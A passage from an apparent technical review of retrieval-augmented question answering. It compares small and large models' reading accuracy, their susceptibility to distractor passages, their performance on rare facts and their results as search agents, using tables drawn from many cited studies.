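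The prompt included an instruction to answer from the context, and 24% of the largest Qwen model's failures were refusals. The 3-billion-parameter version responded to a question about who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* that it couldn't determine this from the context. That response was right if the passage mentioned Andrew Lloyd Webber only in some other connection.

Pandey had also compressed the four models in the table to 4 bits per parameter, which could have impaired their reading. To check this, Pandey ran an uncompressed Llama with 8 billion parameters on 200 of the Natural Questions. It scored 24.0 closed-book and between 16.5 and 17.5 with search. But it searched the same 2% of Wikipedia and wasn't given oracle passages, so the test shows only that poor search results can hurt a model even without compression.

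*Little Brains, Big Feats* (Baturova, Bruches and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on compression. The researchers gave 17 small models the reference documents for 500 questions in Russian, and three language models graded the answers for correctness from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, again at 4 bits, averaged 0.64. The grading was more lenient than exact match and the compression method was different, but a 4-bit model can clearly use the text it is given.

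Training may account for some of the rest. Google had fine-tuned Flan-T5 on a large collection of tasks that included reading comprehension, so Flan-T5-small had already been trained on almost exactly the kind of task in WiTQA. Pandey's models had only general training in following instructions. Flan-T5-small, with 60 million parameters, is a counterexample to Pandey's suggestion that retrieval doesn't work at all below about a billion.

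### Distraction

Pandey's results still contain a real warning, because search engines do return passages that contain no evidence. Amiraz and colleagues measured how misleading such a passage *p* is for a question *q*. They told the model to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer and calculated

DE<sub>*q*</sub>(*p*) = 1 − *p*<sub>LM</sub>(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*)

This "distracting effect" is the probability that the model tries to answer when it shouldn't. Passages above 0.8 are hard distractors, and those below 0.2 are weak ones. The researchers put one of each kind next to the right passage, tried both orders and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions answered correctly.

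| Reader | Right passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3, 3 billion | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Falcon 3, 7 billion | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |

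When the models were given only the right passage, size made almost no difference, and one of the 3-billion-parameter models did slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter one. Size mattered more when a hard distractor (a misleading passage) was added, which lowered the 3-billion-parameter models' scores by about 11 points and the largest model's by 6.

The smaller Falcon model was asked which film has the song "On the Road Again" and was given two passages. One correctly named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The other, a distractor, mentioned a popular but incorrect belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and the model gave that film as its answer. The distractor's distracting effect was 1.00 for this model and 0.04 for the largest Llama.

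Better search doesn't stop irrelevant passages from distracting the model. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages near the top of the results were the most distracting, and that they were even more distracting after a second model reordered the results. Even so, giving the model fewer passages can be a mistake. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), models with 12 to 14 billion parameters did better with 16 passages than with 3 or 8 in all six combinations of model and question set, although the longer lists contained more distractors. Presumably the extra chance of including the answer outweighed the added distraction.

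### Choosing the wrong name

A reader model can also answer incorrectly from a single passage that fully supports the right answer. One WiTQA passage has a sentence about Susanna Wesley that names her parents, ending with Mary White, and then calls Susanna "the mother of John and Charles Wesley". Asked who Charles Wesley's mother was, Flan-T5-small answered Mary White. Maekawa and colleagues found that small models tend to pick the name closest to the words of the question, and here "Mary White" comes directly before "and the mother of". To answer correctly, the model has to link that phrase to Susanna, the subject of the sentence.

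Larger models make a similar mistake when the passage lacks the answer. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that George H. W. Bush had attended Yale. When BM25 supplied a passage about his presidential library, which is on the campus of Texas A&M University, the model changed its answer to Texas A&M.

### When the text contradicts the model

The passage may also contradict what the model has memorised. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Averaged over six kinds of fact, the models gave the memorised answer only about a quarter of the time. Larger models tended to give it more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory.

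Some small models followed the text because they had learned no answer that conflicted with it. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't say who wrote any of the books in the test. This can help a retrieval system, because a model that has learned few facts is less likely to override a datastore that is newer than its training text. It is a drawback if the datastore is wrong, as discussed in a later section.

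Models resolve these conflicts inconsistently. Changing the wording of the question shifted reliance on memory by 80 points or more in some models. Fouilhé and colleagues also replaced the one false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it, and all 31 models became more likely to follow the text, typically by 19 points. Retrieved text usually resembles the longer passage more than the single sentence, so models probably follow it more often than the one-sentence prompts suggest.

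Models can still answer from what they learned in training, even when told to use the text. In *Task Matters* (2025), every model tested did worse when the passage contradicted this learned knowledge, except on tasks that required no knowledge. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) cites research in which models were more likely to ignore a passage the more it differed from what they had learned.

### What training the reader changes

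Atlas and RA-DIT improved a lot after training with retrieved passages, so a small reader's failures without such training are weak evidence of what a model its size can do. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on just 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages. In half of the examples, one passage was relevant and the other four were the most distracting they could find. In the other half, all five were distractors, so the model had to answer without support from the passages. The test questions also came with a mix of ordinary and highly distracting passages, which is why the scores below are lower than those in the previous table.

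| Question set | 3 billion, before | 3 billion, after | 8 billion, before | 8 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.9 | 42.8 | 40.3 | 49.4 |
| PopQA | 35.9 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 50.4 |
| TriviaQA | 67.8 | 74.5 | 73.5 | 82.0 |
| WebQuestions | 41.9 | 49.7 | 40.6 | 51.0 |

The models improved by 5 to 11 points, including on three question sets they hadn't trained on. Training mainly taught the larger model to ignore irrelevant passages and answer from its stored knowledge, rather than to read better. On Natural Questions, its accuracy rose from 12.8% to 32.0% when none of the passages was relevant, but only from 56.7% to 59.8% when at least one was. This helps less if a model has little stored knowledge, and the 3-billion-parameter model gained only 6 points on the same questions without a relevant passage.

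The French company PleIAs trained two much smaller readers, with 350 million and about 1 billion parameters, on far more examples. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes the training set of 3.1 million retrieval exercises, totalling 9.5 billion tokens. To make each exercise, the researchers picked an excerpt at random, had a language model write a question that the excerpt could answer, and used BM25 to find similar excerpts. They varied the number of excerpts from one to ten and shuffled half of the sets, because the relevant excerpt otherwise tended to come first. The models learned to analyse the question, then the sources, and to support the answer with short quotations.

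Langlais and colleagues found both models comparable to the best general models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA questions supplied with ten passages, only a few of them relevant. On 864 questions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama both got wrong, the 350-million-parameter model was fully or partly right on 407. This comparison favors the small model because the team chose questions that the larger models had failed. The developer also ran the evaluation itself and graded the answers with a model from the Gemma family, which it had used to write the training exercises. The result still contrasts sharply with that of Pandey's 360-million-parameter model, which got nothing right with retrieval.

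Whether training helps can depend on the method. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025), reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores by 3 to 7 points on all eight measures, which covered four question sets. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered five of the eight scores. The order of the text also matters. In *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (2026), trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all did better on HotpotQA when the supporting text came first, though some of the gains were smaller for the larger models.

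### How small a reader can be

Baturova and colleagues' test is more realistic than WiTQA because it includes longer documents, comparisons between several sources, and questions about conference talks. All the small models below were compressed versions that run on an ordinary computer without a graphics card.

| Reader | Correctness |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.46 |
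| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.54 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.64 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion (July 2025 version) | 0.71 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-mini, without the documents | 0.47 |

With the documents, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 came within 0.02 of GPT-5-mini, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored almost as high as GPT-5-mini did without them. GPT-5-mini and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 were two of the three graders, so their scores may be slightly inflated. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) gave six open models the right extracts from intelligence reports. The mid-sized models averaged 2.53 overall and the small ones 2.35, but an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 had the highest score for correctness.

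The table also shows that models of a given size have become better at reading. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 did far better than Llama 2, an older model four times as large, although some of that gap may reflect how well each model handles Russian. Li found almost no such progress in stored knowledge. This contrast supports the proposal to keep skills in a small model's parameters and facts in a datastore.

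Whether retrieval raises a small model's overall score also depends on how much it already knows. Let *k* be the share of questions it can answer alone, *g* the share of its wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and *l* the share of its right answers that retrieval spoils. Retrieval helps if (1 − *k*)*g* is greater than *kl*, which means

*k* < *g* / (*g* + *l*)

With ordinary search, Pandey's 7-billion-parameter model had *g* = 8.0% and *l* = 51.2%, so retrieval would help only if the model knew less than 13.5% of the answers, and it knew 18.5%. *Web Search-Enhanced Small Language Models* (Maxutov, Medeu and Varol, 2026) reports much better figures for Qolda, a 4-billion-parameter model built for Kazakh. On questions about Kazakh culture, web search corrected 32.9% of Qolda's wrong answers, with a loss of 16.9%. If that loss is a share of its right answers, search would help as long as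 Qolda knew less than about 66% of the answers. Search raised Qolda's average score on two tests from 60.4% to 76.0%, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 without search scored 64.7%. Qolda could search the whole web, whereas Pandey's model was limited to 2% of Wikipedia.

For a single lookup, a reader can be as small as 60 million parameters if it has trained on reading comprehension and receives one short passage that states the fact plainly, though it will still miss about one answer in five. A general model of about 3 billion parameters without that training can match one of 70 billion when it gets only the right passage, but it loses more accuracy than the larger model when a convincing wrong passage is included. Since real searches often return such passages, a recent model with 3 or 4 billion parameters is a safer minimum, preferably one trained to deal with distractors. Readers below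 a billion parameters look practical only with extensive specialised training, and the evidence for them comes largely from their developer. Questions that take several searches are harder for the reader than single lookups.

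## Common facts and rare facts

How a small model with retrieval compares with a large closed-book model also depends on which facts the test covers. Thousands of documents mention that Dante was born in Florence, so that fact appears many times in a language model's training data. A minor novelist's birthplace may appear only once, or never. Researchers call rarely mentioned facts long-tail facts, because a chart of how often facts appear in text has a few very common ones followed by a long tail of rare ones.

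### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how closed-book accuracy varies with the number of training documents relevant to a fact. They ran an entity linker on 2.1 terabytes of training text to find the people, places and things mentioned in each document and match them to database entries. For each question in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they then counted the documents that mention both the question's main entity and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

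"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" estimated how often a fact appears in training data by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. These counts are too high, because a document can mention both without stating the fact. In a check of one document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information. The counts still predicted accuracy well. The largest model in the open BLOOM family, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when the count was about ten and more than 55% when it was about 10,000.

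Two checks suggest that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Human annotators who could read the relevant Wikipedia page were most accurate on the rarest facts. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents they had counted as relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, which the model had mostly got wrong the first time.

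Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a closed-book model would have to be to know rare facts. They plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of its size, using only questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The points lay close to a straight line. If that line continued, a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match the accuracy of people or of a strong retrieval system, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM has.

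That number is very uncertain. The paper's introduction gives 10<sup>15</sup> as an example, which is a thousand times smaller. Small changes in the slope also change the estimate greatly. Suppose a model needs another 35 points of accuracy. With invented slopes of 5 and 7 points per tenfold increase in size, it would have to grow by factors of 10<sup>7</sup> and 10<sup>5</sup>, respectively. Still, the line shows that, for models like BLOOM, adding parameters was a very inefficient way to learn rare facts.

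Retrieval worked much better. The team gave models from the open GPT-Neo family, which have up to 20 billion parameters, the 300 words around the answer on the correct Wikipedia page. Accuracy rose most on rare facts, and the models then did better on these than on common facts, as people had. When the models instead received three paragraphs found by BM25, they still did better at every level of rarity than the same models without retrieval.

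### Obscure and famous subjects

Counting entities in training text takes a lot of computation, and companies often keep that text secret. *When Not to Trust Language Models* instead measured popularity by the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page, which PopQA records for each question. Larger models did better mainly on well-known subjects. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo scored 15% with 6 billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion, and GPT-3 scored 19%.

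A GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, given one passage found by the Contriever retriever, beat closed-book GPT-3, which is about 65 times larger, on those 4,000 questions and on PopQA as a whole. On the most popular subjects, however, GPT-3 did as well or better without retrieval, because an unhelpful passage could make it give a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The table shows how retrieval changed GPT-3's answers on PopQA.

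| Without retrieval | With retrieval | Share of questions | Top passage contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

When retrieval spoiled a correct answer, the retriever had usually failed to find a passage with the answer in it.

### Adaptive retrieval

Adaptive retrieval, which the same paper introduced, is meant to avoid this harm by searching only when the popularity of the question's subject falls below a threshold. The team set a separate threshold for each of PopQA's 16 kinds of relationship, choosing the value that gave the best accuracy on development questions.

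For example, take 100 questions with exactly the shares in the table above, so that GPT-3 answers 34 correctly without retrieval and 41 with it. Suppose that 60 of them have obscure subjects and 40 have famous ones, and that the correct answers divide as follows. (The division is invented, but the totals in the first two rows and the last are real.)

| Method | Right on 60 obscure | Right on 40 famous | Total |
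|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 11 | 23 | 34 |
| Always retrieve | 23 | 18 | 41 |
| Retrieve only for obscure subjects | 23 | 23 | 46 |
| Make the best choice for every question | 25 | 26 | 51 |

Adaptive retrieval, which retrieves only for obscure subjects, gives 12 more correct answers than never retrieving, all on obscure subjects, and 5 more than always retrieving, all on famous ones. It gives 5 fewer than a perfect choice of when to retrieve would, because popularity only roughly predicts whether retrieval will help. The model answers two of the obscure questions correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it, and answers three of the famous ones correctly only with retrieval.

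The best system in the paper scored 46.5%, compared with 41.2% for the best one that treated every question the same way. Unlike the system in the example, it had GPT-3 write a background passage for popular subjects and then answer from it, which also improved GPT-3's recall. Adaptive retrieval roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little from it, because they could answer so few questions from memory that they needed to search almost every time.

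The accuracy gained by retrieving selectively instead of always depends on how often retrieved passages cause a model to miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. That gain should shrink as retrievers improve and models learn to ignore bad passages, but selective retrieval would still save computation.

A famous subject can also have obscure facts. Maekawa and colleagues counted how often Wikipedia mentions a subject together with a particular relationship. George H. W. Bush is more popular than about 90% of the subjects in their test, but the link between him and his education ranks only around the 42nd percentile. Large models did well on the reverse case, a well-known fact about a little-known subject. Using these counts to decide when to retrieve improved accuracy by up to 10.1%.

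Many current systems let the model decide whether to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models 200 questions on common knowledge and 200 on news that was probably too recent for their training data. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on 39 of the 191 news questions with valid results, but it answered 38 of those 39 correctly.

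This is only weak evidence that models can detect when a fact is rare. More than half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", and GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did noticeably worse on the rest. A question about an obscure nineteenth-century novelist has no such clue. Some models trained to search also search far too often. In *SAAS* (2026), two earlier training methods produced 7-billion-parameter models that searched on at least 99.9% of the questions they could have answered without searching.

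### Larger models and the threshold

The strongest closed-book model in the PopQA experiments was a version of GPT-3. Li tested much newer models on questions sorted into seven tiers of obscurity. A question went into tier 4, for example, if the fourth of the six models used for sorting answered it correctly and the third did not. The last column below shows how much accuracy rose with each tenfold increase in model size.

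| Tier | First sorting model to answer correctly | Points gained per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size unpublished | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

Model size matters most in the middle tiers of difficulty. Nearly all the models can answer the easiest questions, and very few can answer the hardest. This is partly because Li sorted the questions into tiers by which models could answer them.

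Li describes accuracy on each tier with an S-shaped curve, where *N* is the number of parameters:

*T*(*N*) = *L* / (1 + exp(−*k* (log *N* − *m*)))

*L* is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, *k* sets its steepness and *m* sets its midpoint, the size at which accuracy is half of *L*. With invented values of *L* = 90%, *k* = 3 (using base-10 logarithms) and a midpoint at one trillion parameters, accuracy is 0.2% at 10 billion parameters, 4% at 100 billion, 45% at one trillion and 86% at 10 trillion. Someone who tested only the two smallest models would conclude that size hardly matters for these facts.

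This may be what happened with PopQA's obscure questions. Kandpal and colleagues may also have greatly overestimated the model size needed for rare facts by extending a straight line from small models' results. The largest models have since moved the threshold. On tier 6, GPT-5 scored 43.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. OpenAI hasn't published their sizes, so some of the difference may have causes other than size. On tier 7, the best models scored only about 22% to 28%, and some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

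In *LMEnt* (2025), which trained a family of models on the same text, larger models knew more of the facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but size had little effect on rarer facts. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tested models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on PopQA, and the small baseline model, answering without retrieval, missed 84% of the questions.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that the largest models have stored most rare facts but can't always recall them. They tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question about what came next. To test recall, they asked for the fact without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions (where Oasis played their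 first show, and which band played its first show there), and a model had to get all four versions right to pass.

The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the pages.

| | Popular pages | Rare pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | about 96% | about 83% |

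Almost all of the gap between popular and rare facts came from failures to recall stored facts, and thinking closed much of that gap. Missing facts were a bigger problem in Google's smaller Gemma 3 models. The 1-billion-parameter version had not stored 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version had not stored 23%.

The passage may have helped the models guess some answers, though the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. Even the rarest facts in the test appear in Wikipedia, which developers usually include in training data. Li's hardest questions, on which thinking did not help, include some about computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations.

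For facts from Wikipedia, a very large model now needs retrieval much less than GPT-3 did, but the case for giving retrieval to a small model is about as strong as before.

### When few pages state the fact

Rare facts can be hard for retrievers as well. If ten pages state a fact, the retriever has to find only one of them. Suppose each page has a 30% chance of appearing in the results, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is then 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 97%, compared with 30% if only one page states the fact. Real pages aren't independent, but Kandpal and colleagues did find that BM25 was somewhat worse at retrieving answers to questions about rare facts.

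Sometimes no page in the datastore states the fact. Pandey also tried 500 of PopQA's long-tail questions with a datastore covering 2% of Wikipedia, and none of the retrieval methods found any answers. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) examined 1,200 errors by a retrieval system that answers questions about pictures. The subject was missing from the datastore in 26% of them. In another 12%, the subject was there but the retriever missed it. The system's accuracy fell from 74.3% on subjects with more than 10,000 monthly page views to 41.2% on those with fewer than 100.

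When the page exists, finding the answer depends heavily on the type of retriever and how the text is divided. *In-Cell Learning* first used an index of single sentences, and BM25's top result contained the answer for 98% of the PopQA questions. With longer chunks, BM25's top five results contained the answer for 80% of the questions, compared with only 49% for a small vector-based retriever. *When Not to Trust Language Models* also found BM25 better than Contriever for the least popular subjects, although Contriever was better overall. Matching words probably helps with unusual names, which a vector may represent poorly.

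Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, found that vector-based retrievers consistently miss some subjects. For each subject *x*, they took a set *T* of related subjects from Wikidata and used the first paragraph of each one's Wikipedia page as a query. Each search ranked *x* among 800 candidates, the rest of them unrelated to the query. The subject's score is the share of searches in which it came in the top *k*:

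RPS<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) = (1/|*T*|) Σ<sub>*t* ∈ *T*</sub> Hit<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*, *t*)

Hit is 1 if *x* is in the top *k* and 0 otherwise. With *k* = 50, Contriever averaged about 0.11, compared with 50/800 ≈ 0.06 for picking candidates at random. This test is harder than ordinary question answering, because a user's question normally names its subject. Adding background text about hard-to-find subjects to the documents improved results for all eight retrievers tested.

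Even a good retriever can't identify the intended subject of an ambiguous question. Feldman and colleagues checked 45 of their small model's errors on rare PopQA subjects and found 32 wrong retrievals, 12 missing retrievals and only one case where the model had the right fact and didn't use it. One question was about who wrote *Rage*, a title shared by at least five books. Forcing the model to search every time corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

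Page views may also understate how hard rare subjects are. *Think Before You Link* (2026) studied a related task, matching names to their Wikipedia entries, and found that accuracy dropped more for subjects with few Wikidata facts and few Wikipedia translations than one would expect from page views. Retrieval failures caused 72% of the remaining errors. Retrieval still helped most with these subjects, improving an 8-billion-parameter model by 18.8% on those with the fewest Wikidata facts, compared with 3.8% overall. Retrieval can help more with rare facts even if it is less reliable for them, because the closed-book model has more room to improve.

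### The mix of questions behind an average score

An average score depends on the benchmark's mix of common and rare facts. In the 100-question example, the closed-book model correctly answers 18% of obscure questions and 58% of famous ones, while the model with retrieval correctly answers 38% and 45%. The next table changes only the mix and keeps these accuracies the same.

| Share of famous questions | Never retrieve | Always retrieve |
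|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 40% | 34% | 41% |
| 60% | 42% | 42% |
| 80% | 50% | 44% |

Retrieval leads by 17 points in the first row and trails by 6 in the last, with no change in either system.

Published tests differ in how many rare facts they cover. Most TriviaQA questions are about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant training documents, and Natural Questions is heavily weighted towards popular subjects. PopQA has many more questions about obscure subjects. Researchers often report results on only a subset of PopQA, which *KARLA* (2026) describes as 1,399 questions on subjects with fewer than 100 Wikipedia views a week.

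Feldman and colleagues also used a set of 1,399 PopQA questions. This choice probably explains much of why their small model with an index scored about twice as high as the larger SmolLM2 on PopQA but below it on TriviaQA, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

The mix of questions also affects estimates of how much model size helps. Li gives each of the seven tiers equal weight, so the overall gain of 15.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters is the average of the seven gains in the table above. A test made only of tier 4 questions would have shown a gain of about 30 points, and one made only of tier 7 questions about 2.

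A developer choosing between systems can measure accuracy separately for common and rare facts, then weight the results by how often users ask about each. PopQA's page views make it easy to separate the two, but a single score on Natural Questions combines them.

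## When both have search: what a larger model still adds

Most of the comparisons so far gave retrieval only to the small model, but users can now usually have search with either a small or a large model. How much the larger model still adds depends mainly on how many searches a question takes.

### Single lookups

Most SimpleQA questions ask for one fact that a single page can supply. Tavily, a company that sells a search engine for AI systems, reports that GPT-4.1 answered 93.3% of them correctly using only the pages its engine returned. Without search, GPT-4.1 gets about 40% right on the cleaned-up version of the test. The closest figures for a small model with retrieval come from Fang and colleagues, who got 74.0 to 85.2 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, depending on its datastore.

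The gap between the two models is therefore between 8 and 19 points, but it doesn't measure the effect of size, because the models searched different collections. Tavily also has a product to sell, and SimpleQA's answers are public, so a live web search may find pages that reprint them. Amiraz and colleagues, who had no such product to promote, found that models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters did equally well when given only the right passage. A larger model probably adds little to a simple lookup if the search works well.

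### Questions about the news

Recent news is a cleaner test of search, because a model can't have memorised events after its training. Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) tested four models on 1,329 questions about events in 2025, with and without You.com's search engine.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 2.8% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.1% | 80.7% |
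| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.7% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7% | 84.8% |

Search reduced the gap between the best and worst model from 48 points to less than 6. Part of the original gap probably came from the dates of the models' training data. Without search, GPT-5.6 Terra answered 64% of the questions about May 2025 but only 34% of those about December.

These figures also come from vendors. Braintrust sells software for testing AI systems, and You.com sells search. None of the four models is small, so the test can't show whether search would bring a small model up to the same level.

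An independent check by Braintrust includes small models. Its questions come from a test built at Columbia University and described in *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026). GPT-5.1 wrote each question from several news articles about the same event, so that answering it takes more than one source. The results below are for 200 questions that a person had checked. All the models used the same search tool, with at most five searches and five page visits per question.

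| Model | Without search | With search | Searches | Pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | – | 61.5% | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 3.5% | 49.5% | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% | 2.7 | 1.6 |
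| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | – | 11.0% | 3.9 | 0.3 |

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with search beat every model without search, but finished 35 points behind the best model that could also search. It hardly ever opened a page and relied on the short extracts in the search results. Allowing it seven searches instead of five made no difference.

Size explains only part of the ranking. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 led the 8-billion-parameter version by 12 points, but GPT-OSS-120B did much worse than either. Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large model, wrote its search commands in the wrong format on 44% of the questions, compared with 0.5% for DeepSeek and Claude. With only 200 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

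The software around the model also affects accuracy. GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% with OpenAI's own search service instead of the Columbia tool, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 40.0% with Anthropic's. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine why, because neither company discloses enough about how its service works.

### BrowseComp-Plus

Some questions take far more than five searches. OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 of them, which human trainers wrote to be hard to answer but easy to check. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) gives an example that asks for a 1990s television series with one actor born in Tennessee, another who was a Caribbean immigrant, and a third whose father worked in law enforcement for more than 30 years. Each clue fits many people, so a search agent (a model that searches repeatedly and decides when to answer) has to check candidates and rule most of them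 out.

BrowseComp uses the live web, so a score reflects the search engine as well as the model, and results can change from week to week. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. OpenAI's o3 model first searched for pages supporting each answer. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking that those pages supported every clue in the question and looking for more where they didn't. This left 830 questions with an average of six supporting documents each. The team also broke the questions into simpler searches and added the pages these returned, which are often on the right subject but don't give the answer.

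Each search returns the first 512 tokens of five documents. The table compares BM25 with an 8-billion-parameter vector-based retriever from the Qwen3 family. Search-R1 is a Qwen model trained to search, and the version used here has 32 billion parameters. The last column gives the average number of searches with the Qwen3 retriever.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3 retriever | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
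| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 18.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B, high effort | 21.1% | 34.6% | 23.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B, low effort | 4.1% | 13.4% | 1.9 |
| Search-R1, 32 billion | 3.9% | 10.4% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 |

GPT-5 with the Qwen3 retriever scores about 66 points higher than Search-R1 with BM25. Replacing Search-R1 with GPT-5 first adds 52.0 points, and the better retriever then adds 14.2. In the opposite order, the retriever adds 6.5 points and the model adds 59.8. The model therefore accounts for 79% to 90% of the difference, depending on the order. A better retriever helps GPT-5 more than Search-R1 because GPT-5 keeps searching and uses what it finds.

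Size doesn't explain all of the model's contribution, however. With the better retriever, gpt-oss-20B scored 13.4% when set to reason briefly and 34.6% when set to reason at length, which also made it search about 13 times as often. The longer reasoning and extra searches brought it within a point of GPT-4.1. The version with six times as many parameters, also set to reason at length, scored only 8 points more.

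Chen and colleagues also tested oracle retrieval, giving the model all the supporting documents at once. GPT-4.1 then scored 93.5% and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 83.3%. The gap was 10 points, compared with 25 when the models had to find the documents themselves and Qwen3 rarely searched. More than half of the 10-point gap came from questions whose documents were too long for Qwen3's input, so the smaller model could read the evidence almost as well as GPT-4.1.

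A tool for opening full documents raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6% but Qwen3's only from 10.4% to 11.7%, because Qwen3 used it on about one question in four.

BrowseComp-Plus is easier than searching the web in one respect, since its collection always contains the evidence. When the team added general web pages, bringing the collection to nearly 9.8 million documents, Qwen3's score with the better retriever fell from 10.4% to 7.1%.

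The best retriever on one test isn't always the best on another. *T-Search* (2026) kept one search agent fixed and changed the retriever. BM25 trailed on BrowseComp-Plus but did best on two other question sets.

### The software between the model and the search engine

A harness is the program that runs a model's searches and decides how much text to return. Its design matters most for long searches, because everything it returns stays in the model's input until the end. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten that text without making the search worse.

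Their harness first finds 300 passages of up to 1,024 tokens each. A second model compares every word of the query with every word of each passage and selects the best ten. The harness then uses the same comparisons to select the most relevant stretch of each passage, roughly a tenth of its length, and returns only that. If a stretch reappears in a later search, the model answering the question gets a short reference instead of the text. That model can also ask for more of the surrounding document.

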